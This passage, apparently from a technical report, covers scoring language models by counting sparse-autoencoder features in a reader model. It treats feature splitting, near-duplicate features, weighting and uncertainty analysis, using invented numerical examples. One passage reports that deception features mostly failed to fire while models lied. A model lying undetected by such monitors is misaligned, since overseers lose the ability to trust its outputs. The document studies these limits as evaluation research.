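The extra feature shortens the description when the concepts usually occur together, but lengthens it slightly when they are independent. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the approach on images of handwritten digits and got the shortest descriptions from features that resemble pen strokes. Larger dictionaries had features for nearly whole digits, and smaller ones had features for small fragments.

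Description length is therefore a reasonable way to choose one dictionary for a reader model. It would not make counts from different dictionaries comparable, even if an evaluator counted bits instead of firings. For example, if a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 splits into four equally common ones, identifying the active feature takes about 10 bits before the split and 12 after it, for the same text. The bits also measure how rare a feature is, not how much harm it represents, so an unusual compliment could take more bits than a common threat.

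### Atomic features

Activations may be built from a fixed set of concepts, and dictionaries may seem arbitrary only because they are too small or too sparse. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) calls these concepts atoms. It proves that if every activation is a sum of a few atoms, and the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then the atoms are essentially the only efficient way to describe the activations. Any smaller dictionary that describes them exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. The paper also proves that, with suitable sparsity, larger dictionaries recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common.

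The theory predicts that splitting eventually reverses. Suppose there are atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for only one feature learns a general pet feature. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn all the atoms, and the general feature returns.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features. One example is a feature for words that start with "a". For each longer prefix, the table shows the share of words with that prefix on which the best general feature fired.

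| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature was reliable in the smallest dictionary, missed most cases in the medium one and recovered in the largest. When the researchers let as many features fire in the smaller dictionaries as in the largest, the dip disappeared. An L0 that is too low may therefore be the main cause of splitting, which fits the findings of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

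About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. The 70 percent figure is much more encouraging than the result for Llama, but the two are not directly comparable, because a small dictionary contains mostly common features, which are the easiest to recover, and a larger one offers more candidates for a match. A count of rare harms would depend on features that are among the last to be recovered.

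The researchers also compared the two embedding models' dictionaries, which have 131,072 features each. About 11,000 features (8 percent) matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 with at least 0.5. If all models share one set of atoms, as Peng and colleagues speculate, evaluators might someday count the same atoms inside different models. Far too few features currently match for that, and nobody has yet tested the theory on the internal activations of chatbots.

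Even with a complete list of atoms, it would still be unclear how to count them. In the pet example, a text about a dog activates both "pet" and "dog", while a text about a pet lizard might activate only "pet". The same would happen with "fraud" and "invoice fraud". A model whose harms more often have a specific atom as well as a general one would get a higher mean count without doing more harm.

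### Counting neurons directly

An evaluator could avoid choosing a dictionary by working directly with the model's neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that a language model's neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had believed. Single neurons had seemed to respond to unrelated things, but Cammarata blames much of that impression on weak tools and flaws in older networks.

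In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main job. Another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the Qwen3-32B figures depend on how many weak responses one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

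For a reader model, this approach would have the advantage that no dictionary seed, size or sparsity setting could change the count, because the neurons come with the model. The evaluator would still have to choose a firing threshold, and the Titanic neuron shows how much could depend on it. Labels could also mislead. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence.

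Comparing neuron counts between models would bring back the problem of splitting. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones have coarser neurons. A small network might have one neuron for all cars where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If language models behave the same way, a larger model could have more neurons for fraud because it makes finer distinctions, whether it uses those neurons to commit fraud or to recognize it.

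## Why near-duplicate features distort the score

Dictionaries often contain several features for nearly the same thing, partly because of feature splitting. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five coffee features in a single dictionary. Their labels differ, but all five responded to every category of coffee-related phrase, and none responded clearly more to the phrases chosen to fit its label. An evaluator who used this dictionary to count references to coffee could count one mention five times.

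Some of the extra features may not affect the model's output. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studied how the small model Pythia-70M chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". More features fired on plural nouns than affected the choice of verb when the researchers altered them.

### Each copy is an extra vote

The mean count $M$ is the sum of the features' firing frequencies. Suppose concept $c$ appears in a share $p_{cm}$ of model $m$'s responses, and $n_c$ features all fire whenever it appears. Then

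$$M_m = \sum_c n_c\, p_{cm}$$

Each concept's weight is its number of features. In this invented example, concept X has one feature and concept Y has four perfect copies.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with X | 30% | 10% |
| Responses with Y | 10% | 20% |
| Mean count, each concept once | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Mean count, each feature once | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Model A scores higher when we count concepts, but Model B does when we count features. Two copies of Y would tie the scores, and three would put B ahead. A weight of four might be right if Y were four times as serious as X, but nobody made that judgment. The weight also depends on how many copies the evaluator happens to select. If the evaluator can identify only two of the four from their labels, Y gets a weight of two.

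Like splitting, perfect copies do not change $P$, the share of responses in which any feature fires, but they raise $D$, the number of distinct features, from 2 to 5 for both models.

### Redundancy in hundreds of dictionaries

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured redundancy in more than 600 dictionaries, mostly for models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They called two features redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They chose the decoder because it determines what a feature contributes to the rebuilt activation, while the encoder determines when the feature fires. Training also tends to remove duplicate encoders, because two features that always fire together with equal values could be merged into one that rebuilds the activation equally well with less activity. But the usual training objective doesn't directly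 penalize two features that have the same decoder direction and fire at different times.

The researchers ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total feature activity on a token. In the median dictionary, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many redundant connections per feature as the average active feature. This ratio was above 1 in 71.5 percent of dictionaries.

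Near-duplicates were rare overall but common among the most dominant features. Depending on the dictionary design, between 0.2 and 3.8 percent of features in the most dominant quarter had a near-duplicate within that quarter. For the ten most dominant features in a dictionary, the range was 21 to 40 percent. This probably makes the distortion worse for a mean count, because each duplicate adds its own firing frequency and dominant features tend to fire often.

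Zhang and Wang also report that dominant features are less interpretable. They had a language model write a label for each sampled feature, then asked it to use the label to rank three excerpts by how strongly the feature responded. The model got the exact order right 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 percent for the others. Guessing would get it right about 17 percent of the time. Two of the seven dictionary designs did not show a significant gap.

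This difference is small and may not extend to the larger models that evaluators would want to use as readers. In Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only 42 to 50 percent of the dictionaries had a gap in that direction, no more than expected by chance. In Gemma 2 9B, 75 percent did. The researchers didn't test whether the redundancy finding holds in these larger models.

### Three kinds of similarity

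Before repairing a count, an evaluator has to decide which features are duplicates. There are three common ways to compare them.

| Similarity | What it compares | Effect of changing the text |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | What the features add to the rebuilt activation | None |
| Joint firing | When the features fire | Can change completely |
| Label meaning | Descriptions of the features | Changes only if someone writes new labels |

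Researchers often measure joint firing with the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no data. If features $j$ and $k$ fire in shares $p_j$ and $p_k$ of responses and fire together in a share $p_{jk}$, then

$$\phi_{jk} = \frac{p_{jk} - p_j p_k}{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)\,p_k(1-p_k)}}$$

Another measure is Jaccard overlap, $p_{jk}/(p_j+p_k-p_{jk})$, the share of responses with either feature that have both.

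*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have the same decoder direction but never fire together, for example if one covers weak cases of a concept and the other covers strong cases. It also proves that features with perpendicular directions can always fire together, if they represent different concepts that always occur at the same time. Even features with nearly identical directions can have opposite effects on a model's output if the later layers ignore the part that the directions share.

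In real dictionaries, features with similar decoders often fire on different tokens. Zhang and Wang compared where the two features fired in pairs with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, only 30 percent of the pairs in a dictionary behaved like copies, with each feature firing on at least 80 percent of the other's tokens. In 15 percent, one feature's tokens were largely contained in the other's, and in 22 percent the two features fired on largely separate tokens. The rest overlapped partially.

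In one such pair, one feature responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired on the same token only 7 times. When the researchers added either feature's direction to the model's activations, "aim" became more likely as the next word in most of the prompts they tried, so the features seem to have a similar effect in different grammatical settings. A tally per response would often count this pair twice, because many long responses contain both kinds of word, while a tally per token rarely would.

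Labels agree only loosely with decoder directions. Across 95,206 feature pairs, the rank correlation between decoder similarity and label similarity was 0.42. Two copies of a feature can get different labels if the labeling model received different excerpts for each, which can hide duplicates, as with the coffee features. Two unrelated features can also get similar labels if both labels are vague.

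How often two features fire in the same response is the most relevant measure for a mean count, because that is when double counting happens, but it can't show whether they detect the same concept. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) treats features as firing together if both fire anywhere in a block of 256 tokens, and finds that features for mathematics and code tend to form groups. Features for fraud and forged documents might also fire together because the two topics appear in the same texts, even though an evaluator could reasonably want to count both. Comparing the features' decoder directions and reading the texts they fire on can help separate such pairs from true duplicates.

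### How joint firing differs between models

Two features can be near-duplicates in one model's text and separate in another's. Suppose a praise feature and an agreement feature each fire in 20 percent of each model's responses. In Model A they always fire in the same responses, while in Model B they fire independently.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both features fire | 20% | 4% |
| Phi coefficient | 1 | 0 |
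| Mean count, features separate | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean count, features merged | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The models tie if the features are kept separate, but B looks almost twice as sycophantic if they are merged. In the two models' combined responses, phi is 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.4 would merge the features and a cutoff of 0.6 would not. The ranking then depends on the choice of cutoff, which has nothing to do with sycophancy.

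Combining both models' responses can also create a correlation that neither model has. If two independent features each fire in half of A's responses and a tenth of B's, perhaps because A writes longer answers, phi is zero within each model but 0.19 in the combined data.

Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether joint firing depends on the text. They trained five dictionaries of 64 features for a tiny story-writing model, changing only the random seed, and measured how poorly the features' activity matched between dictionaries on a scale from 0 to 2. The mismatch was slightly lower on stories about animals (1.028) than on stories about families (1.054), and the difference was statistically clear. The correspondence between individual features changed more noticeably, differing significantly between topics in 91 of 120 tests. In three larger models, the average mismatch did not clearly differ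 between the topics. These results support the idea that joint firing depends on the text, but they don't show how much this would affect a feature count, because they compare topics rather than different models' writing and match features across dictionaries.

The rule that determines which features fire can add more variation. *MetaSAEs* (2026) points out that under BatchTopK, whether a feature fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Fixed thresholds for each feature, calibrated on five million tokens, make counts of how often features fire together reproducible.

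An evaluator could limit these problems by using a separate reference collection to group the features before scoring any model, then checking whether the features in each group also fire together in each model's responses. If they don't, it would be fairer to report the ranking with and without merging the features.

### Grouping, dropping and weighting

The most direct repair is to put near-duplicates into groups and count each group once per response. For groups $g$, the mean count becomes

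$$M_{group} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\sum_g \max_{j\in g} F_{jr}$$

This gives the correct 0.40 and 0.30 in the first example, but false firings accumulate within a group, as they do in $P$. If four features each fire falsely in 2 percent of responses, independently, the group fires falsely in 7.8 percent. Averaging the members instead of taking the maximum keeps the rate at 2 percent, but a response in which only one of four members fires then counts as a quarter of a detection.

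The groups can depend heavily on the cutoff. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) links two features of a driving model when their phi coefficient is high enough, and treats all features connected by a chain of links as one group. Features at opposite ends of a chain can therefore belong to the same group without being correlated with each other. The main analysis uses a cutoff of 0.35. Lowering it to 0.20 puts 238 of the 258 features analyzed into a single group.

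*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much information one feature's firing gives about another's, keeps the top 1 percent of pairs, and uses an algorithm that looks for densely connected communities rather than simple chains. This produces 814 groups. The information measure is also high when one feature fires exactly when the other doesn't, so an evaluator would have to check that the features in a group point the same way.

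Neither method was designed for scoring, and an evaluator who copied them would lose important features. The driving study discards groups with fewer than three features, and the other discards those with fewer than four. Concept X in the first example has only one feature, so it would disappear from the score. The driving study also leaves out features that fire in fewer than 0.5 percent of scenes. In a safety tally, the same rule could remove the rarest and most dangerous behaviors.

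Keeping only one feature from each group is simpler and works for perfect copies, but with imperfect copies it discards some real detections. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) flags pairs of features in image models as potentially redundant when their Jaccard overlap is above 0.5. About 1,700 features in the image model CLIP had such a partner. If two features fire equally often and overlap by exactly 0.5, a third of each one's firings occur without the other. According to the paper, highly similar features are hard to distinguish automatically from truly redundant ones. Jaccard overlap can also miss a redundant feature. If one feature fires in 100 responses and another fires in 25 of those same responses, their overlap is only 0.25, even though dropping the rarer feature would not change the number of responses in which at least one of them fires.

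Weighting keeps every feature but makes similar ones share their influence. A simple version gives feature $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_{jk}}$$

where $s_{jk}$ is the correlation between features $j$ and $k$, with negative values set to zero, and $s_{jj}=1$. If X and Y are uncorrelated, each copy of Y gets a weight of 1/4 and X gets 1, which again gives 0.40 and 0.30. Weights also change gradually, so a small change in a correlation can't suddenly merge two features.

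This formula does not remove the effect of copies entirely. If X has a correlation of 0.1 with Y, its weight is 0.91 when Y has one feature and 0.71 when Y has four. The total weight of Y rises from 0.91 to 0.98, so Y ends up with about 1.4 times the influence of X, which is still much better than four times. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) sets stricter requirements for weights in benchmarks and similar collections. The weights should treat equivalent items alike, change smoothly, and make "clones" share weight so that copying an item brings no advantage. The paper proposes a general way to construct such weights when the items are points in ordinary geometric space. An evaluator would still have to choose which measure of similarity determines the distances between features.

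### The effective number of features

A single number can summarize how much redundancy a group contains. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ be the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of $m$ features. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one independent pattern of firing. The effective number is

$$N_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{m^2}{\sum_{j,k} r_{jk}^2}$$

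where $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between features $j$ and $k$. The two forms are equal because the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to $m$, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations. Five uncorrelated features have an effective number of 5, and five perfect copies have an effective number of 1.

For four perfect copies and one independent feature, the eigenvalues are 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so

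$$N_{eff} = \frac{(4+1)^2}{4^2+1^2} = \frac{25}{17} \approx 1.47$$

The group contains two concepts, but the effective number is well below 2 because one of them accounts for four-fifths of the variation. If that concept had ten copies instead of four, the effective number would fall to 121/101, or about 1.20, although the group would still contain two concepts. If both concepts had four copies, it would be exactly 2. The effective number therefore measures how evenly the variation is spread rather than how many concepts there are.

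*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses a related measure, the effective rank, to describe how varied the joint activity of a dictionary's features is. The effective rank is usually computed from the entropy of the eigenvalue shares. For the same correlation matrix, this gives 1.65, which is also below 2.

A low effective number is a useful sign that a few repeated concepts dominate a long list of features, but it cannot correct the score. Dividing both models' counts by 1.47 would change 0.70 and 0.90 to 0.48 and 0.61, leaving Model B ahead. Calculating a separate effective number for each model would put their scores on different scales.

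### When redundancy helps

Several imperfect detectors of one trait can be more accurate together than any of them alone. This is why exams have many questions on the same subject. If each of $m$ detectors has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and any two of their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{m} + \left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\rho\right]$$

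Averaging four detectors with independent errors reduces the variance to a quarter of a single detector's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance drops only to 62.5 percent, and if the errors are perfectly shared, it doesn't drop at all. Adding more detectors can never bring the variance below $\rho\sigma^2$.

The benefit of having several features for one trait depends on how the evaluator combines their firings. Suppose five features each fire on 80 percent of responses with the trait and 20 percent of responses without it, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is correct 94 percent of the time. But if the evaluator flags a response when any feature fires, 67 percent of responses without the trait are flagged. Counting a group of features once if any member fires prevents double counting, but it doesn't average out false firings.

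Correlation alone cannot show whether an extra feature is helpful. Suppose a trait appears in 20 percent of responses, and two features each fire on 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, with independent errors. Each feature fires in 20 percent of all responses, and both fire in 13 percent, so their correlation (phi) is 0.56. The driving study's main cutoff of 0.35 would link them as near-duplicates, even though they are two separate pieces of evidence. Requiring both to fire would reduce the false-positive rate from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, though sensitivity would fall from 80 to 64 percent.

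In a reflective score, one trait is supposed to cause all the firings, so an evaluator should expect a high correlation between features. A better test for near-duplicates is whether the features still fire together more often than chance among responses with the same level of the trait, which requires labeled responses. In the example, the correlation would disappear both among responses with the trait and among those without it, whereas it would stay at 1 in both groups if the features were perfect copies that sometimes misclassified responses.

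Features in one dictionary probably share many of their errors, because they all read the same reader model's activations. The deception features that DeLeeuw and colleagues examined mostly did not activate while models lied, so averaging them would not have revealed the lies. If the reader model does not detect one model's subtle flattery, ten flattery features may all fail to activate on it, and their agreement would make the wrong score look more reliable than it is.

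## Choosing weights and reporting uncertainty in a combined score

Even after merging near-duplicate features, an evaluator has to decide how much each concept should count. A composite index is a score that combines several indicators by stated rules. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines income, education and life expectancy into one number per country. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides building an index into ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the results. The handbook is about ranking countries, but most of the steps apply equally well to AI models.

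### Defining the trait before opening the dictionary

The handbook advises starting from what is worth measuring rather than from the available indicators. A feature dictionary makes this advice hard to follow because it offers thousands of ready-made labels. An evaluator who searches it for "flattery" and "praise" will find both and may miss that sycophancy also includes endorsing a false claim. An evaluator who lists the parts of the trait first can see which ones have no reliable feature. The same approach would reveal gaps for the harms whose features Goodfire removed from its dictionary.

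According to the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, defining the concept and the indicators can take up to two-thirds of the total time. The guide recommends five to seven indicators for each part of the concept, with a minimum of three. That is a reasonable target for features too, but adding two unreliable features to a category with one good one would probably make the score worse.

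The OECD handbook also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. An index of innovation performance, for example, should count new products but not research spending. Counting feature firings on the user's request as well as on the model's answer would be the same kind of mistake. If a fraud feature fires on the request, $P$ is 100 percent for every model, including those that refuse.

The evaluator should also choose the features before seeing the ranking. Suppose two models flatter equally often and the evaluator can think of ten reasonable feature lists. If each list were independently and equally likely to favor either model, the probability that at least one favored Model A would be 99.9 percent. Real lists overlap, so the probability would be lower, but an evaluator who sees the results first can often find a list that supports a preferred conclusion. To prevent this, the evaluator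 can choose features using one set of labeled responses, keep only those with similar error rates for every model, publish the list, and then collect new responses for the ranking.

Missing responses also need a rule. A company's filter may return an error instead of an answer, or an answer may be too long for the reader model. Counting a blocked answer as harmless makes sense in a test of the whole product, because the user received nothing harmful, but it would be misleading in a test of the underlying model. Leaving out the blocked prompts doesn't solve the problem, because they are probably the most dangerous ones. The handbook points out that no statistical test can show whether data are missing for reasons related to their own values.

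### Putting indicators on one scale

Firing frequencies already share a unit, the percentage of responses, but adding them without normalization would let the most variable features dominate the score. If a feature for polite agreement ranges from 10 to 60 percent across models and one for weapons advice ranges from 0 to 0.5 percent, the ranking would depend almost entirely on polite agreement. Normalization avoids this by converting the indicators to a common scale.

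| Method | Converted value | Can adding a model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The model's position on that indicator | Yes |
| Standardization | (value − mean) / standard deviation | Yes |
| Min–max | (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | Yes |
| Fixed reference points | (value − low reference) / (high reference − low reference) | No |
| Fixed bands | For example, 0 below 1 percent, 1 from 1 to 5 percent, 2 above that | No |

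*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes min–max as the most common approach. Min–max gives every indicator a range from 0 to 1, but the models with the highest and lowest values set that range for all the others.

### How adding a model can reverse a ranking

This invented example uses two indicators, the percentage of responses that contain insults and the percentage that contain advice on fraud. A higher total means more harm. The evaluator first ranks Models A, B and C, then adds Model D.

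| Model | Insults | Fraud advice | Min–max total without D | Min–max total with D | Total with references 0 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 1.56 | 1.06 | 0.60 |
| B | 10 | 18 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 0 | – | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Without D, Model A has the higher total. After D joins, Model B does, although A and B haven't changed at all. To see why, let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the ranges that min–max uses for insults and fraud. The difference between the two models is

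$$I_A - I_B = \frac{20-10}{R_1} + \frac{10-18}{R_2} = \frac{10}{R_1} - \frac{8}{R_2}$$

so A has the higher total only if $R_2/R_1$ is greater than 0.8. The ratio is 18/20, or 0.9, for the first three models. Model D doubles the range for insults, which reduces the ratio to 18/40, or 0.45, and halves the weight of insults relative to fraud. Standardization has the same problem. With z-scores, A's total is 0.14 higher than B's before D joins and 0.38 lower afterwards.

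Fixed reference points prevent this because a new model can't change them. With 0 and 50 percent as the references for both indicators, A stays ahead of B whichever other models are tested. But choosing the references also sets the weights. With an upper reference of 40 percent for insults and 20 percent for fraud, B would have the higher total, 1.15 against 1.00. The evaluator should therefore set the references before the test and justify them, for example by basing them on rates measured in a fixed group of older models. If a later model exceeds the upper reference, its value should go above 1, because capping it would hide the difference between a bad model and a much worse one.

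### Equal, statistical and expert weights

For categories $c$ with normalized values $x_{cm}$ and weights $w_c$ that add up to 1, the usual composite index for model $m$ is

$$I_m = \sum_c w_c\, x_{cm}$$

Most indices use equal weights. The OECD handbook points out that this is also a decision, and that it can disguise the absence of evidence about the right weights. The result also depends on whether features or categories are weighted equally. If a tally has 12 distinct features for insults and 3 for weapons advice, weighting features equally gives insults 80 percent of the total weight. Weighting the two categories equally gives each weapons feature four times the weight of each insult feature.

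Statistical methods derive weights from the data. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of indicators that varies most, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This tends to give more weight to indicators that are correlated with each other. In the earlier example of four perfect copies of a feature and one unrelated feature, all standardized, the leading component gives each copy a weight of 0.5 and the unrelated feature a weight of zero. This makes the double counting worse and removes the other concept from the score. The method is also unreliable when there are few cases relative to the number of indicators, as with 50 features measured on ten models. Paruolo and colleagues add that such weights do not reflect anyone's judgment of importance and are hard to explain. They report that the method was replaced with a simpler one in an index of market regulation.

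Another statistical method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that make it look best compared with the others. This can be reasonable when countries legitimately pursue different goals. In a safety ranking, the method would put little weight on weapons advice when scoring a model that often gives such advice.

Experts can also set the weights. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes a fixed number of points, such as 100, among the indicators. According to the handbook, experts can handle at most 10 to 12 indicators this way, so they should weight categories of harm rather than hundreds of features. Experts can take severity into account, which firing rates do not show. Because experts will disagree, the evaluator should publish the spread of their weights as well as the average.

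The right way to choose weights depends on whether the score is reflective or formative. In a reflective score, such as one for sycophancy, all the features are supposed to measure one trait, so equal weights are a sensible default and moderate changes to them shouldn't matter much. In a formative score, such as one for overall harm, the weights are part of the definition of harm. Expert weights seem best there because someone has to decide how many insults are as bad as one set of instructions for making a weapon.

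### Stated weights and actual influence

A category with half the weight of another does not necessarily have half the influence on the ranking. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a dean who gives publications, teaching and administrative work equal weight in rating professors. If publication scores have a variance of 7, the other two each have a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78 percent of the variance in the total and each of the others for 11 percent (the paper gives 1.6 percent, but the three shares must add up to 100). The dean could correct this by standardizing the scores. But if teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them and only 0.23 for publications. By this measure, publications have about a third as much influence as teaching, although their weights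 are equal.

To measure influence more generally, the researchers use

$$S_i = \frac{V[E(y \mid x_i)]}{V(y)}$$

where $y$ is the total, $x_i$ is an indicator, $E$ is an average and $V$ is a variance. This is the share of the variance in the total that would disappear, on average, if everyone had the same value on indicator $i$. When the relationship is a straight line, it equals the squared correlation. The researchers calculated it for six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the actual influence. In most cases, the correlations between indicators meant that no set of positive weights could have produced the stated importance.

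An evaluator can run the same check on a feature score. A category can have low influence for a good reason. If every model refuses nearly all requests for weapons advice, that category can't distinguish the models, so the ranking should depend on other harms. Low influence is a problem when models do differ on a serious harm but a larger, less important difference outweighs it in the score.

### When one harm can offset another

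In a weighted average, less of one harm makes up for more of another. The geometric mean allows less of this. It multiplies the values after raising each to the power of its weight:

$$G_m = \prod_c x_{cm}^{\,w_c}$$

The geometric mean penalizes low values, so the evaluator has to apply it to a scale on which low is bad. The table uses invented rates and equal weights to show what happens when low is good instead.

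| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with weapons advice | 0% | 20% |
| Responses with insults | 40% | 20% |
| Arithmetic mean of harm rates | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of harm rates | 0% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of harmless shares | 77.5% | 80% |

The arithmetic means are equal. The geometric mean of the harm rates makes A look perfect, because a single zero makes the whole mean zero. The geometric mean of the harmless shares (100 and 60 percent for A, 80 and 80 percent for B) makes B look slightly safer because its results are more balanced. That ranking isn't obviously right either, since B gives weapons advice in a fifth of its responses.

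For rare harms, the two kinds of mean barely differ. With harm rates of 0.1 and 2 percent, both means of the harmless shares are 98.95 percent. To make the geometric mean useful, the evaluator can compare each rate with a maximum acceptable one:

$$x_{cm} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rate}_{cm}}{\text{limit}_c}\right)$$

If the limits are 1 percent for weapons advice and 50 percent for insults, Model A scores 0.45 and Model B scores 0. Exceeding one limit now reduces the whole score to 0, however well the model does elsewhere.

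Offsetting makes sense when the harms are similar in kind and their damage adds up. A model that produces fewer insults and slightly more crude jokes may do no more damage overall, and a severity-weighted arithmetic mean then estimates the total. Offsetting makes much less sense when one harm is catastrophic or irreversible, because politeness can't compensate for instructions that help someone build a weapon. In theory, a large enough weight could reflect this, for instance by treating one such response as equal to 10,000 insults, but the evaluator would have to defend that number, and few people would agree on it.

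In a similar example from the OECD handbook, neither kind of mean is suitable if economic growth can't make up for environmental damage. One alternative is to compare the models in pairs, add up the weights of the indicators on which each one does better, and choose the complete ranking with the most support. This approach ignores the size of the differences, so 0.1 against 0.2 percent counts as much as 0.1 against 30 percent. It also requires a lot of computation, because ten models can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. For a safety score, it would be simpler to set a separate limit for each catastrophic harm and calculate the combined score only from the remaining categories.

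### A range of ranks

The evaluator could reasonably have made each choice so far differently, and could also have used a different dictionary size, seed or firing threshold. In an uncertainty analysis, the evaluator recomputes the ranking under many combinations of these choices. In each combination, a model's rank is 1 plus the number of models with a higher score. The evaluator then reports, for each model, the range that covers, for example, the middle 90 percent of its ranks across all the combinations.

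Three dictionary sizes, three seeds, three thresholds, two rules for selecting features and four sets of weights make 216 combinations. If the evaluator also resamples the prompts 200 times with replacement, keeping all responses to a prompt together, the total is 43,200 rankings. The reader model has to process each response only once, because its saved activations can be run through all nine dictionaries, and the remaining steps require only arithmetic. The European Commission's *Toolkit* includes COINr, an R package for building and analyzing composite indices.

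Features' index numbers and activation values don't carry over between dictionaries, so the evaluator should vary the rule that selects the features and apply it anew to each dictionary. A threshold that makes each feature fire on a set share of reference tokens is also more comparable across dictionaries than a fixed activation value such as 1.

This invented example has only two choices, the dictionary and the threshold. It shows the scores of three models under all four combinations.

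| Dictionary | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | 20 | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| Small | High | 18 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Large | Low | 12 | 15 | 4 | −3 |
| Large | High | 13 | 14 | 5 | −1 |

Model C always ranks third. A and B each rank either first or second, so the evaluator can say that C has the lowest score but not whether A or B has the highest.

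A sensitivity analysis then shows which choice causes the uncertainty. The formula for $S_i$ also applies here, with $y$ as the gap between A and B and $x_i$ as a design choice instead of an indicator. The four gaps have a variance of 13.25. They average 5 for the small dictionary and −2 for the large one, and those two averages have a variance of 12.25. The dictionary choice therefore has an index of 12.25/13.25, or 0.92. The average gap is 1.5 at both thresholds, so the threshold has an index of 0.

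That doesn't mean the threshold is irrelevant. A higher one narrows the gap in both dictionaries, but in opposite directions. The total index includes such interactions:

$$S_{Ti} = \frac{E[V(y \mid x_{\sim i})]}{V(y)}$$

where $x_{\sim i}$ stands for all the choices except $i$. It measures how much the gap still varies when only choice $i$ changes. The total index is 1.00 for the dictionary and 0.08 for the threshold.

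These formulas assume that the choices vary independently, and they can fail when the inputs are correlated. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores organizations on how efficiently they use AI tokens, reports a basic index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48 for one of its metrics, although the total includes interactions and should never be smaller. The paper attributes this to correlation between the metrics and treats the results as approximate. A design that tests every combination, like the one with 216 combinations, avoids the problem because each option appears equally often with every option for the other choices.

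The right response depends on which choice affects the ranking most. If it is the sample of prompts, more prompts will help. If it is the dictionary, the evaluator can average over several dictionaries or decline to rank models whose order changes between them. If it is the weights, more data won't settle the ranking, because people disagree about which harms are worse. In that case, the scores for each category are more useful than the total.

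The range of ranks depends on which options the evaluator includes, so it is not a confidence interval. Leaving out reasonable options makes the ranking look more certain than it is, and adding unreasonable ones makes it look less certain than it is. The range also does not reflect any error that all the options share, so a model could have a narrow range around the wrong rank.

### How two AI indices handle these choices

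Some indices of companies and countries require the same decisions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their models. Each "yes" adds one point to a company's score. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest, with 95, and Midjourney and xAI tied for lowest, with 14.

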